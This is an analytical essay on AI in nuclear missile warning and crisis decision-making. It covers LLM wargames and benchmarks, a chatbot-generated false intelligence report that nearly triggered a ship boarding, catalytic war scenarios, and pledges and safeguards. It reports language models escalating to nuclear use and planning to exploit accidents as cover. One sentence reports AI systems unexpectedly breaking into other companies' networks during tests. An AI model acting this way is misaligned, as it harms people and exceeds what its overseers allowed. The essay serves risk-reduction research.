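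Automation made the MPs about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Russia, yet they did not find the automated threat significantly more credible or more prone to accidents. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or thought that a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The paper introduces its results by saying that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, which describes the first public sample better than it describes the MPs.

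The experiments suggest that people can react to a rival's automation even when they do not expect it to change what the rival will do. This is harder to apply to missile warning, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether a warning centre uses AI. An AI filter on a satellite also leaves the launch decision with a person, so it may worry people less.

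If leaders believed that a rival's warning system was prone to false alarms, they might avoid triggering it, or put their own forces on alert in case it made a mistake. The experiments dealt mainly with defying the threat or backing down, so they cannot show which reaction is more likely. They also included no questions to Russian or Chinese participants about American automation.

### Language models as national leaders

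Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and write text in reply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

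On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announced intention, and neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, were used in 95% of the games. Escalation reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, but a rule that sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one turned both into all-out war. No model made even a minimal concession, including when it was losing.

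The rules partly explain these results. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game outright. In some scenarios, models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. People also use nuclear weapons in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series played by military officers, officials and academics who could hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. The two sets of games had different rules, so comparing their rates would not show whether models are more aggressive than people. However, Payne cites an earlier simulated US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

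GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, although he acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines. Launch on warning imposes a much shorter deadline, but it differs from the deadlines in the games because waiting predictably meant defeat for a losing model, whereas a leader who receives a false alarm loses nothing by waiting.

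The rule that produced accidental escalation came closest to testing misperception. It took effect at least once in 86% of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, and the opponent saw only the action. Some models then planned to exploit the confusion, for example by using an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. But the opponent always knew that the move was real and was uncertain only about the intention behind it, whereas in a false alarm the event itself is in doubt.

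In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

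The gap between the two studies' results is smaller than it looks, because 2% is a share of single answers and 95% is a share of whole games. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the scoring and from models responding to each other's escalation.

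Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This would be a serious flaw in an adviser, since two officers could ask the same question and receive opposite recommendations. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. Engineers could reduce it, but officers might then get the same answer every time without seeing how evenly balanced the alternatives were.

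Answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Russia's rate was close to France's, and China's was just below Britain's. Some of these differences may reflect real policy. In a small follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An analyst who used such a model to predict an opponent's behaviour could not easily tell whether an answer came from knowledge of doctrine or from a stereotype in the training data.

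Small changes in the prompt affected some models. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points, and GPT's by 4.2. The prompt's language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese to advise a player who could win at once by launching, with no possibility of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Their own prompts were all in English, so neither study tested Russian or Chinese.

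These results are more relevant to AI that interprets signs of preparation for an attack, or that advises leaders, as Russian Defence Ministry researchers have proposed. They have little bearing on the software that would detect a missile, because picking plumes out of infrared images does not involve weighing threats, reputations or deadlines.

Neither Payne's games nor the multiple-choice scenarios appear to have required a model to judge whether an ambiguous warning was real. Researchers could test this by giving a model a satellite report of five missiles, with a stated false-alarm rate and no radar confirmation, and asking for the probability of an attack. They could then change only the level of political tension and see whether the model's estimate moved as far as Bayes' rule requires. They could calculate the correct answer, which they can't do when the question is whether to threaten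 nuclear war.

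## How an attack could be blamed on the wrong actor or misread

In Payne's games, the main uncertainty was the opponent's intentions. Leaders in a real crisis can also believe in an event that never happened, blame a real event on the wrong actor, misjudge its purpose, or misjudge what the opponent's AI can do. A single crisis can involve several of these errors, but leaders need different evidence to correct each one.

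| Error | Example | Evidence that could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an event that did not happen | A report places nuclear weapons parts on a ship that has none aboard | The original data behind the report |
| Blaming the wrong actor | Moscow believes that Washington ordered a Ukrainian drone strike | Intelligence on who planned and launched the strike |
| Misjudging the purpose of a real event | Officers take a strike on a radar for the start of a nuclear attack | Whether other preparations for an attack are under way |
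| Misjudging the opponent's AI | Leaders believe a company's inflated claims about tracking warships | Comparison of the claims with the ships' real movements |

Better missile detection mainly helps with false alarms, in which no attack is under way. Even a perfect sensor could confirm that a missile was in the air, but not who had ordered the launch or why.

None of these errors requires AI. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the crew also targeted a third jet without firing. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the Navy for months. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the rest of the strike group first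 realised that something was wrong when a legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." If a warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening, there would be no pilots to radio a correction.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated through the US military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN's website that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four people familiar with it.

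An analyst at US Special Operations Command had written the report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for official intelligence reports, and sent out the report.

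The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air.

Officials caught the error just before the operation, when they "dug deeper" into the report. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they called off the boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst with the discovery, but this seems to be a misreading of CNN, since that analyst had produced the report. It is unclear who the officials were or what made them look again.

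One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". No official has publicly confirmed the story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that the Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that commercial and government chatbots are not necessarily very different.

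The preparations are better supported than the claim that the two countries came close to war, because several sources described the preparations, while the claim about war is one anonymous person's judgement. For the boarding to lead to war, China would have had to respond with force and the United States would then have had to escalate.

This case involved American intelligence work, not a missile-warning system or any Russian or Chinese system. It can't be used to estimate how often missile-detection software would be wrong. The officials could also postpone a boarding while they checked, whereas a president facing a missile attack may have two or three minutes.

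The case is still relevant to strategic warning, where analysts combine reports and intercepts in much the same way. The standard format probably made the error harder to notice, because readers expect that an analyst has checked any report in that format. The Jerusalem Post reports that US officials have complained that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. A reader who doesn't know which tool produced a finding can't judge how much to trust it.

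Human involvement did not prevent the error. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the chatbot misled the military "under direct human supervision". A person chose the question, received the answer and circulated it. Other people caught the error by re-examining the evidence, but only after aircraft had taken off.

If China had noticed those aircraft and the boarding party, it would have seen real preparations for a hostile act without knowing that a mistake had prompted them.

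*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports similar lessons from two Chinese analysts. Shen Yi of Fudan University warned of the risks of putting speed before verification, and Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime's research institute, called for checking information against several sources. The newspaper has an interest in publicising American failures, but the advice applies equally to China's own warning system.

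### Drone strikes on Russia's warning radars

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two radar sites in Russia's missile-warning network, one at Armavir in southern Russia and the other at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Liang's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir. Images of Orsk showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* described the Armavir strike as apparently the first of its kind on Russia's strategic defences.

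Ukrainian officials gave a reason tied to the conventional war, and one told Reuters that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This is plausible for Armavir, which could probably detect the American-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. But Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, calculates that the radar there could cover only a small part of the war zone, and notes that the missiles were already getting past Russian defenses. The Orsk radar is too far away to have helped Russia in Ukraine.

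Officers in Moscow could have seen the same strikes as preparation for an American nuclear attack. A country that wanted to destroy Russia's missiles in their silos would have a reason to blind the radars first, so that Russia could not launch the missiles in time. According to RFE/RL, the Armavir radars have a range of about 6,000 kilometres and cover the eastern Mediterranean, among other regions. Without them, Russia would be less able to detect a missile launched from a submarine there, or to recognise a false satellite warning of such a launch.

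Acton thinks the strikes probably did little harm to the network, which has some redundancy. The greater danger was that Russia might expect more of them. If Russian leaders came to doubt that they would see an American attack coming, they would be more likely to launch on a false or misinterpreted warning.

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could see Ukrainian strikes on its radars as preparation for a nuclear attack only if it wrongly blamed a nuclear-armed state. Acton does not believe Washington ordered the strikes, but argues that senior Russians must at least have wondered whether it did. President Putin had already accused "Anglo-Saxons" of blowing up the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

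Software could make this mistake too. Suppose engineers train a model on peacetime data to recognise preparations for an American first strike. To use invented figures, the chance of an attack on a warning radar might be 50% in the week before such a strike and 1 in 10,000 in an ordinary week. An attack on a radar would then multiply the model's odds of a first strike by 5,000. But while Ukraine is regularly sending drones into Russia, the chance in an ordinary week might be 1 in 50, so an attack should multiply the odds by only 25. Unless the engineers had allowed for the war, the model would overstate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 200.

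Russia's known responses were accusations and warnings. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated on 25 May that the United States might have known about the strikes or even directed them. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed Washington for failing to stop Ukraine. He said the United States would feel the consequences, according to Report.az's *Ryabkov warns of asymmetric response to Ukraine’s attacks on Russia’s military targets* (2024). He also promised to thwart further attacks on the radars, according to a Reuters report carried by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI. There is no public evidence that Russia raised the alert level of its nuclear forces over the strikes.

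Russia's official doctrine already allowed nuclear use after a conventional attack on its nuclear command system. Acton advised taking this threat "seriously rather than literally", since a nuclear response would have been out of proportion to the damage. That September, a journalist asked the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether mass drone attacks could be grounds for using nuclear weapons. Peskov replied that nobody should connect the two, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kremlin on possibility of nuclear strike after drone attacks on Russia* (2024). He was talking about drone attacks in general, not those on the radars.

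A year later, Russia reacted in much the same way to a larger attack on its nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck strategic air bases in five Russian regions. TASS's *Russia demands immediate US, UK reaction to recent Ukrainian attacks* quotes Ryabkov demanding that London and Washington act to stop the escalation. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider’s Web yet to come* (2025) reports that Russian forces meanwhile carried out large missile and drone strikes on Ukraine.

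In both cases Russia publicly blamed Western governments but did not treat the attack as the start of an American attack. This is reassuring, but the circumstances made the attacks easy to interpret. Ukraine had been at war with Russia for more than two years and had an obvious motive. In 2024 the United States had also complained to Ukraine about the radar strikes, and press reports of the complaint may have helped convince Moscow that Washington had not ordered them. An unclaimed attack on a radar during a confrontation between Russia and NATO would be much harder to interpret.

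The United States might not respond calmly either. Acton recalls that the first Trump administration explicitly threatened that it might use nuclear weapons if anyone attacked the US warning system.

### What is inside the warhead

A warning system can track a missile perfectly and still not show whether it is nuclear-armed, because some missiles, such as Russia's Oreshnik, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026) lists three uses of the Oreshnik against Ukraine, in November 2024, January 2026 and May 2026, all without a nuclear warhead. Kovalenko, an expert quoted in the article, said that in this form the missile drops 36 dummy bodies and does less damage than its appearance suggests.

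Nobody watching the missile's flight could have confirmed from sensor data whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. The engine's plume depends on the rocket, not on the explosive it carries. Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, so after the engines stop, a conventional warhead released at the same speed and angle as a nuclear one follows the same path through space. When warheads re-enter the atmosphere, air resistance slows them at rates that depend on their mass and shape, but engineers can give both kinds the same mass and shape. Any difference would also appear less than a minute before impact. The radiation from a nuclear warhead is far too weak for a distant satellite or radar to detect.

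A better classifier therefore cannot solve the problem. It might identify an Oreshnik with near certainty, but if the readings would be the same with either warhead, then by Bayes' rule they cannot further change the odds of a nuclear attack once the missile is identified. Training the model on past flights would not help much. All three Oreshnik strikes were conventional, so the model would tend to predict a conventional warhead, yet Russia would presumably use a nuclear one in very different circumstances.

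Leaders would have to rely on other evidence, such as any unusual activity that intelligence agencies had noticed at a warhead storage site before the launch. The size of the attack also matters. A single missile cannot destroy a large nuclear force, so leaders lose little by waiting to see what it does. Waiting would be harder if the missile were heading for the capital or a command centre, where even one nuclear warhead could prevent them from giving an order.

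Russian and Chinese officers face the same uncertainty about American weapons. A B-52 bomber, for example, can carry nuclear or conventional cruise missiles. An American conventional strike on a Chinese radar or missile base could look like the beginning of a nuclear attack, because officers could take both the weapon and the target as signs of one.

### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

A "catalytic nuclear war" is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party provokes. Johnson (2021) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that during the Cold War people mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other while escaping harm itself. This never happened, but Johnson argues that cyberattacks, AI and drones now make catalytic war more plausible, because a third party no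 longer needs a nuclear weapon to provoke one.

A third party could break into a warning network, plant false data where intelligence analysts or their software would find it, or spread faked recordings and news. Johnson thinks that attacking warning satellites or radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make such attacks easier. Publishing a fake news story takes far less skill. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was also a nuclear power. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious.

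Asif evidently believed the story without making even the simplest checks, but he only posted a message. A deception would have to get past more checks to start a nuclear war.

| What has to happen | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| False information reaches officials | Easy with faked media, much harder inside a protected warning network |
| They believe it | Plausible for a while, but other sensors and intelligence may contradict it |
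| They blame the other nuclear power | Plausible between hostile countries, since tracing a cyberattack can take longer than a missile's flight |
| They conclude that a nuclear attack has begun | Difficult without matching signs of a launch |
| They launch before anyone finds the truth | Very unlikely in peacetime, and less so in a crisis under launch on warning |

If each of these five steps had a 1 in 10 chance, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. If a crisis raised each chance to 1 in 2, the total would rise to 1 in 32. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much more likely a third party would be to succeed if it acted when the two powers already expected the worst of each other. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. An intruder who controlled the software that fuses the sensor data could show the same false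 attack on every screen, removing the disagreements that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Faked media is the easiest route but the least likely to trigger a launch by itself. A convincing video of an American president announcing an attack would not register on any satellite or radar. It would more likely make leaders more suspicious, so that if their warning systems then happened to produce a false alarm, they would give it more weight.

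Fakes can also make people doubt true information. Defense One (2026) reports a warning from the American special operations commander, Frank Bradley, that simple AI tools are eroding leaders' confidence in digital information. His own staff had made deepfakes as a joke, and he said outsiders probably could not have told they were fake. In a crisis, leaders might dismiss a real message from their opponent explaining that a launch was an accident. Any crisis channel's value would depend partly on whether leaders could be sure who was at the other end.

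An intrusion might also come from the other nuclear power without anyone there having ordered it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports concerns from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson warns that an autonomous AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. If it interfered with a nuclear command network, the country under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival intended the interference, and could misjudge this even after tracing the intrusion to the right country.

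Jiang describes how even software meant for defence could lead a country to misread what another is doing. One country's AI detects suspicious activity and responds automatically. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A third party could start such an exchange by causing the suspicious activity, without having to fake a missile attack.

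Parts of this scenario have already occurred outside the military. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Nuclear command networks are probably far better protected, but the incidents make it harder to assume that a government ordered every sophisticated intrusion that comes from its territory.

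### Misjudging the opponent's AI

Leaders also act on what they think the other side's AI can do, often knowing little beyond what its owners claim. An April article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described posts by a Chinese company, Jing'an, that said it had located more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. The company also said it had recorded more than 100,000 military-related movements and had earlier tracked communications between B-52 bombers near Venezuela. US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could break into stealthy American communications, but were still worried by the rise of such companies.

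It is hard to judge the system's quality from the number of movements without knowing how many were wrong. Surface ships are also much easier to find than submarines on patrol. An American planner who accepted the claims without question might conclude that China could track most of the US fleet, and move ships or bombers earlier in a crisis to protect them. One who dismissed the claims completely might send forces close to China, believing that nobody would notice. Chinese researchers face the same problem when they estimate how quickly American AI could find China's mobile missiles.

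Such mistakes are hard to correct because a government that proves what its AI can do may help its opponent to defeat that AI. A government may also benefit from the error. China has little reason to deny an exaggerated claim that it can track American ships if it wants to deter them from approaching. The United States may want to reassure China that Chinese missiles are safe, but it cannot easily prove that American software is unable to find them.

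Public failures provide some evidence, but people can interpret them in opposite ways. A Chinese officer who read about the ship could conclude that American forces act on bad AI reports, or that American officials catch such reports in time.

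## Pledges and technical safeguards against false warning

Governments could prevent some of these misjudgements by telling each other how they use AI in their nuclear forces. So far they have mostly offered short statements that people will stay in control. These statements vary in wording, and few cover missile warning.

### The wording of the pledges

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saalman considers this an advance, because earlier Chinese documents had not specified which weapons people should control. A Chinese position paper from December 2021, for example, called for people to control "relevant weapon systems" and be able to suspend them at any time.

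China returned to the older phrase in its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and to control "all relevant weapons systems", without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. The wording may be general simply because the passage covers military AI as a whole, and the passage does not withdraw the 2024 statement. But the word "relevant" lets China decide which systems to include, and a satellite that detects missiles may not qualify as a weapons system.

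The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which Saalman quotes, comes closer than any other American text to covering missile warning. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and a missile warning informs such a decision. When Saalman's survey appeared in February 2026, the Trump administration had not published its own review, so it was unclear whether the promise still held.

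Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which the rule applies only to a "major military operation". Involvement is also a weaker condition than control, since an officer who merely approves a machine's choice is involved in it.

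China's account of the meeting contains no such agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xinhua reports that Xi, speaking about the safety of AI in general, said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

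Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day for a three-way meeting that *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) calls unprecedented. Xinhua published the full text of the resulting declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The last of its four points repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or human control, so it does not commit Putin to anything on either.

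Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, calls the system that delivers launch orders automated but not automatic. That describes how the system works now, and Russia could change the system without breaking a promise. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not yet formally renounced them.

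| Statement | What it asks of people | Does it cover missile warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Control "relevant" weapon systems and take ultimate responsibility | Probably not |
| US posture review, 2022 | Stay in the loop for actions that inform a nuclear decision | Yes, but an officer who reads a model's output may be enough |
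| Bessent on Trump and Xi, 2026 | Be involved in military decisions | Only if declaring that an attack is under way counts as one |
| Three-way declaration, 2026 | Nothing about AI | No |

### What a launch pledge is worth

A government could keep the 2024 promise and still let AI produce all the information its leader has about an attack. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore necessary but not enough, as Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He points out that governments have no agreed definitions of the principle and no way to hold each other to it. He also worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a menu of responses written by an algorithm and overlook better ones that are not on it.

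The pledge does exclude the worst design, in which an alarm launches missiles by itself. The imaginary warning system from the discussion of probability raises a false alarm about once every two years. If it were connected directly to missiles, it would start a nuclear war by mistake just as often. If officers and leaders reviewed each alarm and rejected 99 of every 100 false ones, a mistaken war would start about once every 200 years. This benefit is real, since people did reject the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

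How large it remains depends on what those people can see, and the pledge keeps a person in the chain without giving that person any independent evidence. If they came to trust the system so much that they rejected only half of its false alarms, mistaken wars would come about every four years, and AI would have to cut the number of false alarms fiftyfold just to restore the earlier level of safety.

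The pledge may forbid something no government wants to do today, since even Perimeter reportedly leaves the last step to a crew. But a government that came to fear a disarming strike might find full automation more attractive, and a public promise would make the change more embarrassing to admit.

### Could anyone check?

A launch pledge at least concerns something physical. A country could show foreign inspectors a launch centre, its crew, and the steps the crew follows to authenticate an order and fire. This would be modest evidence, because inspectors would see only one site on one day, and software that bypassed the crew could be running elsewhere. Software is harder to verify than missile numbers, because missiles are hard to hide and slow to build, while engineers can copy a program in seconds.

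A promise about AI in warning would be even harder to verify. Satellite images can't show new detection software, and letting a rival examine the software would help the rival deceive the government that uses it. Saalman notes that the United States publishes far more about its nuclear command system than China does, which makes it difficult to compare the stages at which each would apply human control.

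Saalman suggests starting instead with specific AI functions, because technical, media and industry reports describe these more evenly across countries than official policy does. Diplomats could then discuss software that removes sunlight from infrared images, for example, separately from software that decides whether an attack is under way. Perry World House sees another opportunity in AI's commercial origins. Companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified programme. Either approach would make a pledge clearer but would not prove that a government was keeping it.

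Pledges that nobody can verify may still hold if each side has its own reasons to keep them. A false alarm endangers both the country that receives it and the country the attack seems to come from, so both have an interest in good checks on warnings. This interest is weaker where leaders expect to lose their missiles if they wait to launch.

### Launch notices

The Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 showed that advance notice of a launch could be useful, but that it helps little if it never reaches the radar crew. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. They send the notices through risk-reduction centres that they agreed to set up in 1987. The hotline between their leaders dates from 1963.

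All these arrangements are separate from New START, so they did not lapse with the treaty in February 2026. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send notices under the 1988 agreement. But an agreement helps only while both sides carry it out, and their relations have become much worse since 1988.

New START's limits on deployed weapons ended when the treaty expired, and its inspections and data exchanges had stopped even earlier. Perry World House notes that no treaty has replaced it. Losing the inspections and data exchanges matters most for strategic warning, because analysts who no longer receive routine data about missiles and bombers will find it harder to recognise an unusual movement.

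Advance notice of a missile launch adds no delay in a crisis, because a computer can compare it with a detection in seconds. But it helps only when the detected launch is real. It could not have prevented the false alarms of 1983, when a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight for a missile launch, or 1980, when a computer chip failed. An attacker could also announce a test as cover, so a launch should be dismissed as a test only if it matches the announced time, place and direction, and no more missiles should be dismissed than were announced.

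China's missile tests are another reason for launch notices. According to Perry World House, China fired a missile into the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight outcomes of Xi's state visit to Washington that September, none of which is an agreement to announce missile launches.

### Hotlines and the AI incident channel

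The September meeting produced a US–China dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The governments scheduled the dialogue's next exchange for November. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the incident channel to a nuclear hotline. But the official sentences it quotes from each government do not define an incident, name the offices that would answer, set a time for a reply, or mention nuclear weapons. The planned military memorandum may be more useful for a false missile alarm.

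Even a hotline that works perfectly is of limited use in a false alarm. Suppose a Chinese satellite mistakenly reports five missiles rising from Montana, and Beijing calls Washington. The Americans would deny launching anything, but they would also deny it if they were attacking, so their denial should hardly change China's estimate of the probability of an attack.

Hotlines are more useful for explaining a real event than for disproving a false warning, because an admission is more credible than a denial. If Washington reported that it had fired one missile by accident and supplied its course, Beijing would have some reason to believe it, since an attacker gains little by announcing a launch.

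Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's AI did something unexpected, its government could call to explain that nobody had ordered the action, or that officials were still looking for the cause. The call would be more convincing if the government also did something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting down the software or sharing the technical details needed to block it.

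Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer a call from the United States. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but AsiaOne's report on the proposals quotes Freeman as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

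The balloon incident is an imperfect comparison, because China had little to gain from answering then and would have much more to gain from answering if American officers wrongly believed that Chinese missiles were in the air. But Freeman's point about hierarchy still applies, since a duty officer who wants to answer may lack permission. China's leaders could address this by authorising the officer in advance to confirm a test or report an accident.

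### Safeguards inside the warning centre

A country can change its own software and procedures without anyone else's consent. The five measures below address different failures and take very different amounts of time.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessment for each sensor | A combined score conceals one faulty sensor | Almost none to display, but 9 to 14 minutes if leaders must wait for radar |
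| Advisory AI output | A wrong classification sets forces in motion | The time officers need to judge, about three minutes in American practice |
| Display of raw measurements | A confident label conceals an ambiguous signal | Probably under a minute for a trained officer |
| Testing on deceptive inputs | Decoys, planted data or rare natural events fool the model | None in a crisis, but slower software updates |
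| Longer decision time | People run out of time to find an error | Possibly the whole option of launching before impact |

**Separate assessments.** Fusing sensor data reduces the effect of noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails. Richter and Tom describe dual phenomenology as giving up some of that advantage in return for a second, distinct way of recognising a missile. But command-centre software can provide both by showing a satellite score, a radar score and a combined score side by side, with almost no delay.

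A rule that requires the two sensors to agree before anyone acts leaves less time to decide. In Blair's timeline, waiting for radar would leave the American president only two to seven minutes.

The rule also suits ballistic missiles better than other weapons. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off much weaker infrared signals, so a satellite may never confirm what a radar has detected. A strict two-sensor rule would then prevent a country from launching on warning of an attack with these weapons. This might matter little to China, because Richter and Tom think its work on detecting them mainly serves air and missile defence.

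Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that stop an AI's output from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could have helped in June 1980, when a conference call about a false alarm triggered a routine that launched an American command aircraft. With a firebreak, an alarm could summon people but could not move forces without a separate order. Preparations would start a little later in a real attack.

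A warning centre could require officers to record their own judgement before they see the model's output, because labelling that output "advisory" does not make them question it. This would take time, but it would show commanders how often the officers and the model disagreed, and which was right.

**Raw measurements.** An officer who can see the infrared image behind an alert can challenge its label. The workload seems manageable in peacetime. An American satellite system registered about 8,000 infrared events in 2014, or about 22 a day, which is few enough for a crew to look at every one. During a war, missiles and burning targets across a region would produce too many events for a crew to check them all. Raw radar data are harder to judge by eye than an image, so crews would need training and perhaps a simplified display.

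AI could help with this checking. Agahi suggests using it to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for odd sensor readings that indicate a fault. Both checks could run alongside the main system with little delay. But an attacker might begin by jamming or blinding sensors, and a model could misclassify this as a fault. Operators who receive a fault report should therefore check another sensor rather than cancel the alarm on that basis alone.

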